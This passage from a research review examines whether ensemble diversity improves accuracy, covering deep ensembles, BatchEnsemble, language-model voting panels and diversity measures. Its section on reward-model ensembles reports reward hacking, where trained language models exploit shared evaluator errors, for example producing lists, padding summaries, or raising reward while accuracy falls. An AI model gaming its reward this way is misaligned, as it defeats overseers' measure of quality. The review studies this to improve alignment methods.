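Theisen and colleagues also fine-tuned 25 copies of the language model BERT on each of seven small language tasks. The DER was below 1 on all seven, and voting helped little. The copies started from separate pretraining runs with different random seeds, so their similarity didn't come from a shared starting point. Theisen and colleagues think the models were large relative to the data and could easily fit it exactly.

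They leave open why diversity falls once members fit their data. Capacity changes both accuracy and disagreement, so these experiments can't separate their effects, as a test with fixed member accuracy could. They also cite a finding by Abe and others that encouraging diversity during training brings no significant benefit.

### An ensemble that is nearly one model

A more direct test is to compare two ensembles of the same network that differ mainly in how much their members share. BatchEnsemble stores one set of weights for all members, and each member multiplies each shared weight by a factor computed from two short vectors of its own. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so four separate networks need 1,048,576 for that layer, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 266,240.

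Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained four-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ran each experiment with five random seeds. They also tested a dropout ensemble, which runs one network four times and switches off a random tenth of its units each time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Per-input mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | not applicable |
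| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Dropout ensemble | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 |

Zamyatin and colleagues call the last quantity Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their formula is for per-input mutual information. BatchEnsemble's value is close to zero, and it is no more accurate than a single network. It took 61 minutes to train, compared with 15 for the single network and 75 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, its members almost never disagreed, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction.

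This is good evidence that an ensemble fails when its members are almost identical, but weaker evidence that more diversity always brings more accuracy. The dropout ensemble had more than half the deep ensemble's mutual information and no accuracy gain. On heavily corrupted versions of the images, it had half the deep ensemble's mutual information (0.088 against 0.176) and about the same accuracy (57.8% against 57.5%). Zamyatin and colleagues also tried a version of BatchEnsemble in which each member's weights could vary more. Its mutual information rose from 0.002 to 0.010, but its accuracy fell to 93.1%.

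The result may not carry over to larger models. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported bigger gains with wider and deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to scale, and suspect that the original gains came more from capacity than from ensembling.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models score a language model's outputs by how much people would like them, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Training often produces outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, which is known as reward hacking. Averaging several reward models should help if they are wrong about different outputs. But the reward models often start from the same pretrained model, and researchers suspected early on that this made them too alike for averaging to help much.

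In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each on its own random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. They hoped that disagreement between the copies would show which comparisons were worth paying people to label, but choosing 4,096 comparisons this way worked no better than choosing them at random.

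To find out why choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. Disagreement within the ensemble had a rank correlation of only 0.25 to 0.36 with the ensemble's actual error, even with 42 members. They suspected that the members were too similar, but they didn't compare ensembles with different pretraining. They also noted that random choice may work well for summaries, where many comparisons could be equally informative.

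Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles that differed mostly in diversity, because their members came from the same pool of reward models. To build the pool, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, with almost the same accuracy on held-out data. They then built some ensembles from five models with different pretraining seeds, and others from five models that shared a pretraining seed but had different fine-tuning seeds.

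Each ensemble picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model judged how often the pick beat an ordinary summary. At the largest size, the average single reward model won 85.3% of the time, ensembles with a shared pretraining seed won 87.3%, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds won 90%. Few experiments in this literature vary diversity so cleanly, and more diversity clearly helped. It helped much less when the task was writing summaries faithful to the source, where every reward model favoured very short summaries.

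Reward models trained with different seeds still had a lot in common. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against the ensembles and looked for outputs unlike those people had preferred. About 8% of the preferred chat responses were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 50% of the trained model's responses. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and lost their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Training against individual reward models caused the same changes, so averaging the reward models' scores couldn't prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the outputs far from the reward models' data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

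Later work has mostly supported them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n, so four times as many members halve the shortfall. But it adds that reward models with a common base may develop correlated errors, and that averaging can't remove shared mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), different seeds or even different models don't guarantee different errors once training starts to exploit the evaluators. If every member overrates long answers by one point, the average does too, and disagreement among the members won't reveal the error.

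*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on school mathematics problems, where the reward was the average confidence of four models from different developers that a solution was good. The model improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, which probably made the reward easier to exploit, but the other three stayed fixed and came from other families.

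*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) is one partial exception. It trained ten small scoring layers on top of a single shared language model, and these still disagreed about the same pairs of responses, so a common base doesn't remove all diversity. But the layers can disagree on some responses and still share errors on others, and reward hacking depends on the shared errors.

### Panels of language models

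Language models often make the same mistakes, so an ensemble of models from different companies may be less diverse than it seems. Among 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They found the same tendency on a second leaderboard, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Every pair of models was above that baseline.

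Members that share a wrong answer can outvote a member that is right. Suppose only one of three members is right on a question with four options. If the other two pick wrong options at random, they agree a third of the time and outvote the correct answer. Otherwise all three answers differ, and a random tie-break picks the right one a third of the time. The ensemble gets 22% of such questions right. If the two wrong members agree 60% of the time instead, it gets only 13% right.

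Kim and colleagues then found that, on the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, after adjusting for other features. This fits the view that common origins make models alike. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed, which fits the rival view that models become more alike as they become more accurate.

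They simulated hiring rather than voting. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random, used it to rank job applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have deserved rejection, so shared errors may explain only part of the overlap.

The Colombian law benchmark is a more direct test, but the conclusion depends on the baseline. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the 15-model vote scored 84.3% on the 305 multiple-choice questions. The table compares that score with three baselines.

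| Baseline | Accuracy | Vote's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% | +9.7 points |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% | −6.2 points |
| Vote if the same models had independent errors | about 99% | about −15 points |

The vote removed 38% of the average model's errors, a good result by Theisen and colleagues' standard. It still did worse than the four strongest models, and the benchmark's researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because models fail together. Shared errors do explain most of the gap to 99%. But the vote falls short of the best model partly because it counts the weakest model, at 57.7%, as much as the strongest.

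Some shared errors also came from the questions themselves. Two of the ten hardest asked about an official resolution that the models hadn't received, one depended on a recent court ruling missing from their training data, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. More varied models wouldn't have done better on these without the missing documents. Such cases were rare, though. There were only five questions that all 15 models missed, and 95 that all of them got right.

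Weak members matter less if we compare a mixed ensemble with the best team of repeated answers from a single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for Fermi estimation, in which the task is to guess a quantity to within an order of magnitude. Although errors were less correlated between answers from different models (0.59) than between answers from the same model (0.91), none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best single-model team.

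The average correlation between two models' mean errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme quantities. Models from the same family weren't noticeably more alike than others. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key explained little of it.

Large panels run into the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that adding judges beyond five brought almost no benefit, and that the number of effective votes levelled off at 2.3 to 3.1, depending on the dataset. The formula for effective votes explains why: at the judges' average error correlation of 0.39, five judges give 1.95 effective votes and an unlimited number would give only 2.56.

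The paper concludes that no weighting of the judges could produce a third independent vote. Pairs is an exception, but real panels' errors seldom follow a pattern that a combiner could learn to reverse.

### Which measures and which baselines

These studies support the case in different ways, because they measured likeness differently and asked the ensembles to beat different things.

| Study | How it measured likeness | What it compared the ensemble with |
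|---|---|---|
| Theisen and colleagues | Disagreement relative to average error | Average member |
| Turkmen and colleagues | Mutual information between answers, latent correlation of errors | Ensembles of equal size chosen by other rules |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Disagreement, similarity of weights, per-input mutual information | One network, a dropout ensemble and a deep ensemble |
| Gleave and Irving | Variance of predictions | Random choice of training examples |
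| Eisenstein and colleagues | Agreement on rankings and top choices | Average single reward model |
| Kim and colleagues | How often wrong answers match | Random wrong answers; no ensemble tested |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | How often wrong answers match | Best model |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Correlation of errors | Best team made of one model |

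Only Turkmen and colleagues used mutual information between predicted labels, and they used it to choose models, not to explain why an ensemble failed. Pairwise mutual information can't simply replace the DER, because members with the same mutual information can have very different accuracy. Suppose any two members of a large ensemble disagree on 9.5% of balanced yes-or-no questions, which gives a mutual information of 0.547 bits. If the members are 95% accurate with independent errors, the DER is 1.9 and a vote removes nearly all the errors. If they are 80% accurate, the DER is 0.475 and a vote can't remove even half of them.

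## The case that low diversity is a by-product of strong members

Members that are nearly always right must nearly always agree, so an ensemble with little diversity may just have good members, and pushing them apart could make the ensemble worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this view by training hundreds of ensembles with a reward for diversity. The reward mostly harmed ensembles of large networks. They also assembled more than a thousand ensembles from separately trained networks, and the best of these had strong members and little diversity.

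### Splitting the loss in two

Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's log loss into two parts:

ensemble loss = average member loss − Jensen gap

They measure diversity by the Jensen gap, which is the ensemble's gain over its average member. The gap is named after Jensen's inequality, which implies that this gain is never negative on log loss. Unlike per-input mutual information, the gap depends on the true label, but on their CIFAR-10 ensembles it correlated strongly with three measures that don't.

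The table works through one easy picture and one hard one for an ensemble of two members. Losses are in bits.

| Picture | Members' probabilities for the true label | Average member loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, members alike | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.074 |
| Easy, members apart | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.322 |
| Hard, members alike | 0.30 and 0.30 | 1.737 | 0 | 1.737 |
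| Hard, members apart | 0.30 and 0.60 | 1.237 | 0.085 | 1.152 |

Diversity rises on both images, but the ensemble gets worse on the easy one and better on the hard one. A member that already gives the true label 95% probability on the easy image can raise it by at most 5 points but can lower it much further, while a member at 30% on the hard image can raise it by up to 70 points.

Members' predictions can also diverge without changing the ensemble's prediction. If the two members on the easy picture go from 0.95 each to 0.90 and 1.00, their average, which is the ensemble's prediction, stays at 0.95. The gap grows by 0.002 bits, and the average member's loss grows by the same amount.

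The Jensen gap, like disagreement and pairwise mutual information, tends to make strong members look less diverse. Log loss can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed the average member's loss, which is small when the members are strong.

### Training members to differ

Instead of training the members separately, Abe and colleagues trained them together and added a term to the loss that rewarded them for differing or, with its sign reversed, for agreeing. They tried four versions of this term:

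- the Jensen gap
- the variance of the members' probabilities for the true label
- the divergence between each member's prediction and the average of the others
- per-input mutual information

They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, with four members each (three on ImageNet). The small networks were ResNet 8 and LeNet. The large ones, such as ResNet 18 and DenseNet 121, are much more accurate and often overconfident. They counted an ensemble as better or worse only if its accuracy differed from that of ordinary ensembles by more than two standard errors.

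| Reward for | Networks | Ensembles | Better | No significant change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing | Small | 86 | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Differing | Large | 134 | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Agreeing | Small | 82 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Agreeing | Large | about 150 | 24% | 50% | 26% |

Encouraging diversity helped most small-network ensembles and harmed most large-network ones. Discouraging it harmed most small-network ensembles, but about three quarters of the large-network ones did as well as before or better. The four versions of the diversity reward gave broadly similar results. For example, rewarding per-input mutual information improved 16 of 20 small-network ensembles. Of the 34 large-network ensembles, it improved only 7 and worsened 17.

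These percentages include every reward strength that Abe and colleagues tried, but a developer would use only the best one. The standard errors on CIFAR-10 are probably also too small, because they formed the ordinary ensembles there by choosing four networks from the same five. Still, if only a tenth of the settings helped large networks, careful tuning would not have gained much.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they trained ensembles of three ResNet 18 networks with the Jensen gap as the reward. Ordinary training gave 71.49% accuracy. A moderate reward for differing gave 71.10%, a strong one gave 70.16%, and a mild reward for agreeing gave 71.37%. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so the smallest of these differences may be noise, but the 1.3-point loss under the strong reward is unlikely to be.

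Rewarding the Jensen gap amounts to training the ensemble as a unit. The moderate setting weighted the ensemble's loss and the average member's loss equally, and the strong setting gave the ensemble's loss 90% of the weight. It seems odd at first that, on ImageNet, the ensemble was less accurate on new pictures when training optimized it more directly.

Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, had already found a similar split between small and large networks. Rewarding diversity improved ensembles of LeNet5 and of a network with one hidden layer, but ensembles of ResNet 20 trained this way did no better than ordinary ones and sometimes did worse. They attribute this to the reward applying only to the training data. Large networks fit that data almost perfectly, so their loss on it is close to zero, and diversity can't exceed the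 loss. The reward can therefore add almost no diversity on the training data, although the members may still differ on new data.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the rewards in the 2023 experiments did make large networks more diverse on test images, while the ensembles became less accurate.

### Which answers change

To find out why, Abe and colleagues took the test pictures on which the reward had produced the most disagreement and checked how an ordinary ensemble classified them. The ordinary ensemble was right about most of them, so the reward had mostly disturbed correct answers, as in the easy picture above. Disturbing only the wrong answers would require knowing in advance where the errors were.

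Small networks and the trees in random forests also had correct answers disturbed. Abe and colleagues argue that large networks suffer more because so many of their answers are confident and correct. An ensemble of ResNet 50 networks, for instance, gave about 55% of its ImageNet answers with at least 90% confidence, and about 95% of those were right. Small networks give more uncertain answers, which disagreement can improve.

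If this explanation is right, rewarding members for differing should stop doing harm when their outputs have no upper limit, because one member's overestimate can then cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues retrained large networks to minimize squared error on unbounded outputs, and the reward improved 12 of 16 ensembles. They also tried label smoothing, which trains networks to be less confident. It reduced the harm but did not remove it, which only partly supports the explanation.

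They are less sure why discouraging diversity is harmless for large networks and sometimes helps. One hypothesis is that enlarging a network that already fits its data mainly makes its predictions vary less from one training run to the next. Penalizing disagreement might have a similar effect. They did not test this.

### Strong members or varied members

Rewarding ensemble members for differing usually makes them worse. Combining networks of different designs avoids this problem, so Abe and colleagues also built ensembles from a pool of 304 separately trained networks. They formed 1,477 ensembles of four networks that performed similarly but could differ in design, and compared them with 25 ensembles whose members shared a design.

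When the average member was equally good, the mixed ensembles generally had a lower loss. But the best ensembles overall had the strongest members, even though those members gave nearly identical predictions. The same was true on images that differed from the training data. Abe and colleagues describe this as an opportunity cost, because selecting for diversity means giving up the larger gain from selecting better members.

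The size of that loss depends on the pool of models. The pool in this experiment ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to far more accurate networks, and across such a range differences in strength easily outweigh differences in diversity. The loss is smaller when choosing among models of about the same quality, and for that choice the same experiment favours the mixed ensemble.

Abe and colleagues next varied the size of the members. The best random forests had the deepest trees and were the most diverse. Ensembles of ResNets improved steadily as the networks became wider or deeper. Small networks became more diverse as they grew, which helped the ensemble. Beyond a certain size they became less diverse, and the ensemble kept improving only because its members did. Theisen and colleagues found a similar turning point in the ratio of disagreement to error.

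*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) measured how often equally good models give different predictions for the same input. Size and accuracy usually rise together, but its results help to separate them. Larger models consistently disagreed less when they were also more accurate, but disagreement hardly changed when the extra size did not improve accuracy. This suggests that members become alike because they become accurate, not merely because they are large. Ensembles still improved accuracy in that study.

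### An ensemble or one larger model

If better members leave less for an ensemble to gain, training one larger network may be simpler. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet 18 networks with a single WideResNet 18-4, which they treat as the higher-capacity model. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on a newer set of similar pictures.

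The ensemble and the larger network also tended to improve on the same pictures. Abe and colleagues calculated how much each improved on a single ResNet 18 for every picture, and the two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer pictures. They would expect about the same correlation between two ensembles, or two single networks, of equal quality. They conclude that disagreement among members on an input mostly indicates how much a larger model would improve there.

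They also tested the idea that diversity makes ensembles more reliable on unfamiliar data. Among single networks, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on a shifted one quite closely. Ensembles, including those that combined networks of different designs, followed the same relationship, so they did better on shifted data only to the extent that they did better on ordinary data. Members disagreed more on shifted pictures, but no more than on ordinary pictures about which the individual members were equally uncertain.

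The study shows that one network can match an ensemble, but Abe and colleagues acknowledge that finding that network is not always easy and can take a lot of compute. They still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. If an ensemble is made of the largest models available, there may be no larger single model to compare it with.

Other work disputes the result on shifted data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites Zhang and Bottou (2023), who found that an ensemble of small networks substantially outperformed one larger network on shifted data, although the two did about equally well on ordinary data. It also cites a 2025 study that reached the same conclusion with matched numbers of training steps.

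Language models trained on a fixed amount of text are another exception. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained models on 200 million tokens (pieces of words) and extrapolated how far the loss could fall. The loss of a single model would level off at 3.43 as the model grew, and the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would level off at 3.34 as members were added. Three such models were enough to get below 3.43. With 150-million-parameter models, the ensemble's loss would level off above 3.43, so the strength of the members still mattered.

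The best single models did not make the best ensemble, however. Training with more passes over the data and a weaker penalty on large weights made each member overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found a milder effect in 2025. When they tuned that penalty for the whole ensemble instead of for one model, a weaker penalty was best on three of four tasks. The error rate fell from 19.2% to 18.5% on a graph task and from 3.31% to 3.16% on a tabular task, but did not improve on images.

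Ensemble gains need not come from diversity. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried stopping training when the ensemble's loss stopped improving, instead of stopping each member separately. The members trained for longer and the ensembles improved, but diversity rose on one task, fell on another and hardly changed on the other two.

The newest evidence is from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured how an ensemble's gain over its average member changes with the size of language models. In the published model families they studied, making a model ten times larger reduced this gain by 24% to 37% and reduced the model's avoidable loss, meaning the loss above what a perfect predictor would have, by 36% to 51%. Ensembling therefore gains less in absolute terms as models grow, but recovers a larger share of the avoidable loss. The increase in share depends on an estimate of the perfect predictor's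 loss, which nobody knows. If that loss were zero, which is implausible for human text, the share would shrink as models grow in the four published families they tested.

They argue that this goes against the 2022 conclusion about single larger models, at least in spirit, although most of their own ensembles lost to a larger model. A pair of 371-million-parameter models did beat one 759-million-parameter model trained on the same text, with a loss about 1% lower. A 598-million-parameter model trained on more text, with the same compute as the pair, tied with it. Their estimates of the size at which pairs start to win range from 20 billion parameters per member to more than a quadrillion, depending on the model family and on how they match the budgets. On specialized text such as chess games and chemical formulas, many of their ensembles already beat single models.

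### Forced diversity and natural similarity

Rewarding ensemble members for differing changes both their diversity and their quality. The harm that Abe and colleagues found from this reward in large networks therefore doesn't show that similarity among ordinary members is harmless. To test that, we need to compare ensembles whose members are equal in quality but more alike in some ensembles than in others.

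An experiment by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues comes close. They trained pairs of small language models in three ways. The first pair was a single model for the first 62.5% of training, then two copies that trained separately on the same text in different orders. They trained the second pair the same way, but also rewarded one model for disagreeing with the other. The third pair trained separately from the start. The table gives losses in bits per byte of text for models with 2.8 million parameters.

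| Pair | Average member loss | Gain over the average member | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared most of their training | 1.542 | 0.007 | 1.535 |
| Shared most of their training, with a reward for disagreeing | 1.554 | 0.020 | 1.534 |
| Trained separately | 1.542 | 0.030 | 1.512 |

The reward nearly tripled diversity, but the members' loss rose by almost as much as diversity did, so the ensemble barely improved. In models of up to 51 million parameters, the higher loss offset 93% to 106% of the added diversity. This confirms the 2023 result for language models.

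The separately trained pair was four times as diverse as the pair that shared its training, with no loss of quality, and made a clearly better ensemble. The models in the shared pair were alike because of their shared training, not because they were strong, and their similarity made the ensemble less accurate. The evidence comes from one pair of each kind, but it agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' results for reward models with different pretraining seeds.

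Strong members agree on most inputs because they are right, but this does not explain why they would choose the same wrong answer when they are both wrong. Kim and colleagues found that language models often do this, and that more accurate models do it more. Strong models may get only ambiguous or mislabelled questions wrong, which would make their shared errors partly a by-product of strength. Or they may have learned the same mistakes from similar data, in which case more varied members would help.

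Forced diversity may work better if the reward acts on the right inputs. One option is to give more weight to the examples that earlier members got wrong, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* warns that large networks make few mistakes on their training data, so later members may learn misleading patterns from the few that remain. Another is to reward disagreement on extra data, as Lee and colleagues did with unlabelled images. Abe and colleagues list five earlier methods that did this. All five reported gains, but most were two points of accuracy or less, or applied only to particular tests such as detecting unfamiliar inputs.

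## Does diversity predict accuracy gains when member accuracy is held fixed?

If low diversity causes ensembles to fail, then among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the more diverse ones should gain more from voting. If low diversity is mostly a by-product of strong members, diversity should predict little about that gain once we know how accurate the members are.

Most collections of ensembles don't allow this comparison, because the ensembles differ in both accuracy and diversity. Suppose three members are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Any two disagree on 18% of questions, and the majority vote is right on 97.2%, which is 7.2 points above the best member. In a second ensemble, the errors are still independent, but the members are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. Pairs now disagree on 36.7% of questions on average, and the vote is right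 on only 86.8%, which is 3.2 points below the best member. The weaker members caused both the extra disagreement and the worse vote, so correlating disagreement with gain across these two ensembles would wrongly suggest that disagreement hurts.

### Every set of three models

Kim's July 2026 audit found that a vote among three language models seldom beats the best of the three. It also measured how much of the link between diversity and gain remains after controlling for accuracy. It used 30 models on 453 MMLU-Pro questions (4,060 possible sets of three), 22 models on 400 TruthfulQA questions (1,540 sets) and 20 models on 578 MuSiQue questions (1,140 sets). On average, a set's vote scored 3.7, 2.7 and 7.1 points below its best member, respectively.

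In every set, the best member missed at least one question that one of the two weaker members got right. But a vote of three corrects the best member only if both weaker members are right, and it overrules a correct best member whenever both are wrong. The vote overruled a correct best member 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as it corrected a wrong one.

Kim also picked the best member using a random half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, which removes the advantage of hindsight. The vote then beat that member in 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4% of sets, instead of 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61%.

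The table gives rank correlations between each of four measures and the ensemble's gain over its best member, before and after controlling for member accuracy. Error overlap is the number of questions that both members of a pair missed, divided by the number that at least one of them missed. Focal diversity is high when few other members miss the questions that one chosen member misses.

| Measure | MMLU-Pro, raw | Controlled | TruthfulQA, raw | Controlled | MuSiQue, raw | Controlled |
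|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | −0.69 | +0.29 | −0.62 | +0.25 | −0.59 | −0.13 |
| Double fault | −0.48 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.52 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Error overlap | +0.52 | −0.21 | +0.54 | −0.18 | +0.52 | +0.16 |
| Focal diversity | −0.49 | +0.11 | −0.50 | +0.09 | −0.60 | −0.34 |

In the raw columns, disagreement appears harmful and overlapping errors appear helpful, as in the example above. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, disagreement had a correlation of about −0.92 with the members' average accuracy, so the sets that disagreed more tended to have weaker members.

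For the controlled columns, Kim ranked the sets by gain, by the diversity measure, and by the accuracy of the best and the average member. Kim then used regression to remove from the gain and diversity rankings whatever the two accuracy rankings could predict, and correlated what was left. With accuracy controlled, the signs on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA match the case for diversity, since sets with more disagreement and fewer shared errors gained more. On MuSiQue, where almost no set gained anything, the signs mostly don't match it.

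### How much of this is arithmetic

Kim's identity for the error rate of a vote of three also gives its gain G over the best member:

G = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

where B is the best member's accuracy, D the average double fault of the three pairs, and F the share of questions that all three miss. Of two sets with equally good best members, the one with one point less double fault gains three points more, unless F differs too.

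The negative controlled correlation for double fault was therefore close to guaranteed. It isn't spurious, since a vote improves when its members share fewer errors. But when double fault and accuracy gain are calculated on the same questions, a correlation between them is weak evidence that measuring diversity would help anyone choose an ensemble.

The correlation also weakens under a stricter control. Two sets of three models can have the same best and average accuracy but different individual accuracies, such as 90%, 80% and 70% against 90%, 75% and 75%. When Kim controlled for all three accuracies, the correlation for double fault weakened to −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, −0.20 on TruthfulQA and −0.07 on MuSiQue. The uncertainty interval includes zero on MuSiQue, and also on TruthfulQA if a different program extracts the models' answers.

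In the most demanding test, Kim calculated accuracy and diversity on a random half of the questions, fitted a linear model of the gain, and used it to predict the gain on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The accuracies of the best and the average member explained 54%, 39% and 59% of the variation in gain on the three benchmarks, and adding a diversity measure raised this by at most 6 points. With all three members' accuracies in the model, the figures were 60%, 51% and 65%, and no diversity measure improved the prediction meaningfully.

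This is the strongest result so far for the view that diversity is mostly a by-product, but it may understate what diversity could contribute. Half of the questions is only 200 to 289, a small sample for estimating shared errors. The identity also ties measured double fault to measured gain, so the two share sampling noise, and a model fitted to both will fit some of that noise.

Kim lists further limits. The three benchmarks used different models, so differences between their results are weak evidence about question types. Kim had to drop questions that any model answered in an unreadable form, and the remaining questions were easier. On MuSiQue, which has free-text answers, the "vote" counts how many members are right, whatever they wrote. The study covers only unweighted voting. All the correlations are observational, though Kim cites an experiment by Baek and colleagues, D-FUSEr, in which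 deliberately changing how models' errors were distributed improved a majority vote.

### A correlation adjusted for accuracy

Part of the trouble is that the usual diversity measures have different ranges at different accuracies. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and the weaker model is right only where the stronger one is. Their error correlation is 0.61. Two models that are both right 80% of the time can have an error correlation of 0.70 and so look less diverse. Yet each model in the second pair correctly answers some questions that the other misses, amounting to 4.8% of all questions, while the weaker model in the first pair can't correct any of the stronger one's errors.

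Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, divides the error correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. The first pair then scores 1, and the second still scores 0.70. Call the share of questions on which only the weaker model is right the rescues, and the share on which only the stronger model is right the damage. If the stronger model has accuracy p, the weaker one q, and the adjusted correlation is φ, then

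rescues = q(1 − p)(1 − φ)

damage = rescues + (p − q)

The second line shows why gaps in accuracy matter so much. Combining the two models can spoil some of the stronger model's correct answers and fix some of its errors. However different the models are, the share of examples it could spoil exceeds the share it could fix by exactly the stronger model's lead in accuracy.

Ali tested this on all 45 pairs of ten open-weight models. Each model answered every question 24 times, and the weaker model's answers had 40% of the weight in the pair's combined vote. The table gives the share of the variation in gain that each quantity explained.

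| Predictor | SuperGPQA (3,000 science questions) | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | Digital forensics (98 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| Adjusted correlation | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| Accuracy gap | 56% | 18% | 68% |
| Formula with rescues and damage | 71% | 28% | 73% |

Plain error correlation predicted almost nothing. The adjusted version predicted well on the largest dataset but poorly on the other two, where the accuracy gap was at least as informative. The formula in the last row combines the two. On SuperGPQA, voting produced about 34% of the possible rescues and about 17% of the possible damage, so the predicted gain is 0.34 × rescues − 0.17 × damage. For the two pairs above, this gives +0.8 points for the equally accurate models and −3.3 points for the unequal ones. The formula also held on SuperGPQA questions that Ali had not used to fit it, with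 a rank correlation of 0.80.

Ali also simulated pairs of models with fixed accuracies, varying only the dependence between the models. With equal weights, the gain fell from 20 points at an adjusted correlation of −0.3 to 7 points at 0.5 and about 1 point at 0.8. Real pairs on SuperGPQA had adjusted correlations between 0.48 and 0.78, where the simulated gain is small but not zero. The largest real gain was 2.7 points. The pairs that gained most were complementary models of similar strength, not the two most accurate models.

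### Diversity measured on unrelated tasks

A measure taken from the same questions as the vote will always be tangled up with its result. Tieman and Markou avoided this by measuring diversity on chat prompts and testing the ensembles on ten benchmarks. They collected repeated responses from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared responses to the same prompt with a compression program. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression, and xy is two texts joined together, the distance between x and y is

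(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two responses each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined text compresses to about 2,000 bytes and the distance is about 1. If the joined text compresses to 1,400 bytes, the distance is 0.4.

Two responses can also be close because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, recalculated the distances, and kept only the part of the real distance that the shuffled texts didn't predict. The remainder reflects the order of the text. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, based on the idea that models that write alike also reason alike, but they acknowledge that the measure compares outputs and doesn't identify any mechanism inside the models.

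They used these distances to compute a Vendi score for each of the 501,942 possible ensembles of five. The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct members, from 1 for five copies of the same model to 5 for five unrelated models. They compared each of the 200 highest-scoring ensembles with others whose members had a similar average accuracy and similar gaps in accuracy. They matched the ensembles on half of each benchmark's questions and tested them on the other half, over 20 random splits. They used a regression to correct for the small differences in accuracy that remained after matching.

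An ensemble answered only if at least three members gave the same answer. The table shows results per 100 questions.

| | Correct, diverse ensembles | Correct, matched ensembles | Wrong, diverse ensembles | Wrong, matched ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 72.4 | 71.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 79.2 | 76.6 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.2 | 12.4 | 42.7 | 47.0 |

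The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. On the tenth, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, they gave fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. When most members are wrong, a more diverse ensemble reaches a majority less often, and here it lost some correct majorities along with the wrong ones.

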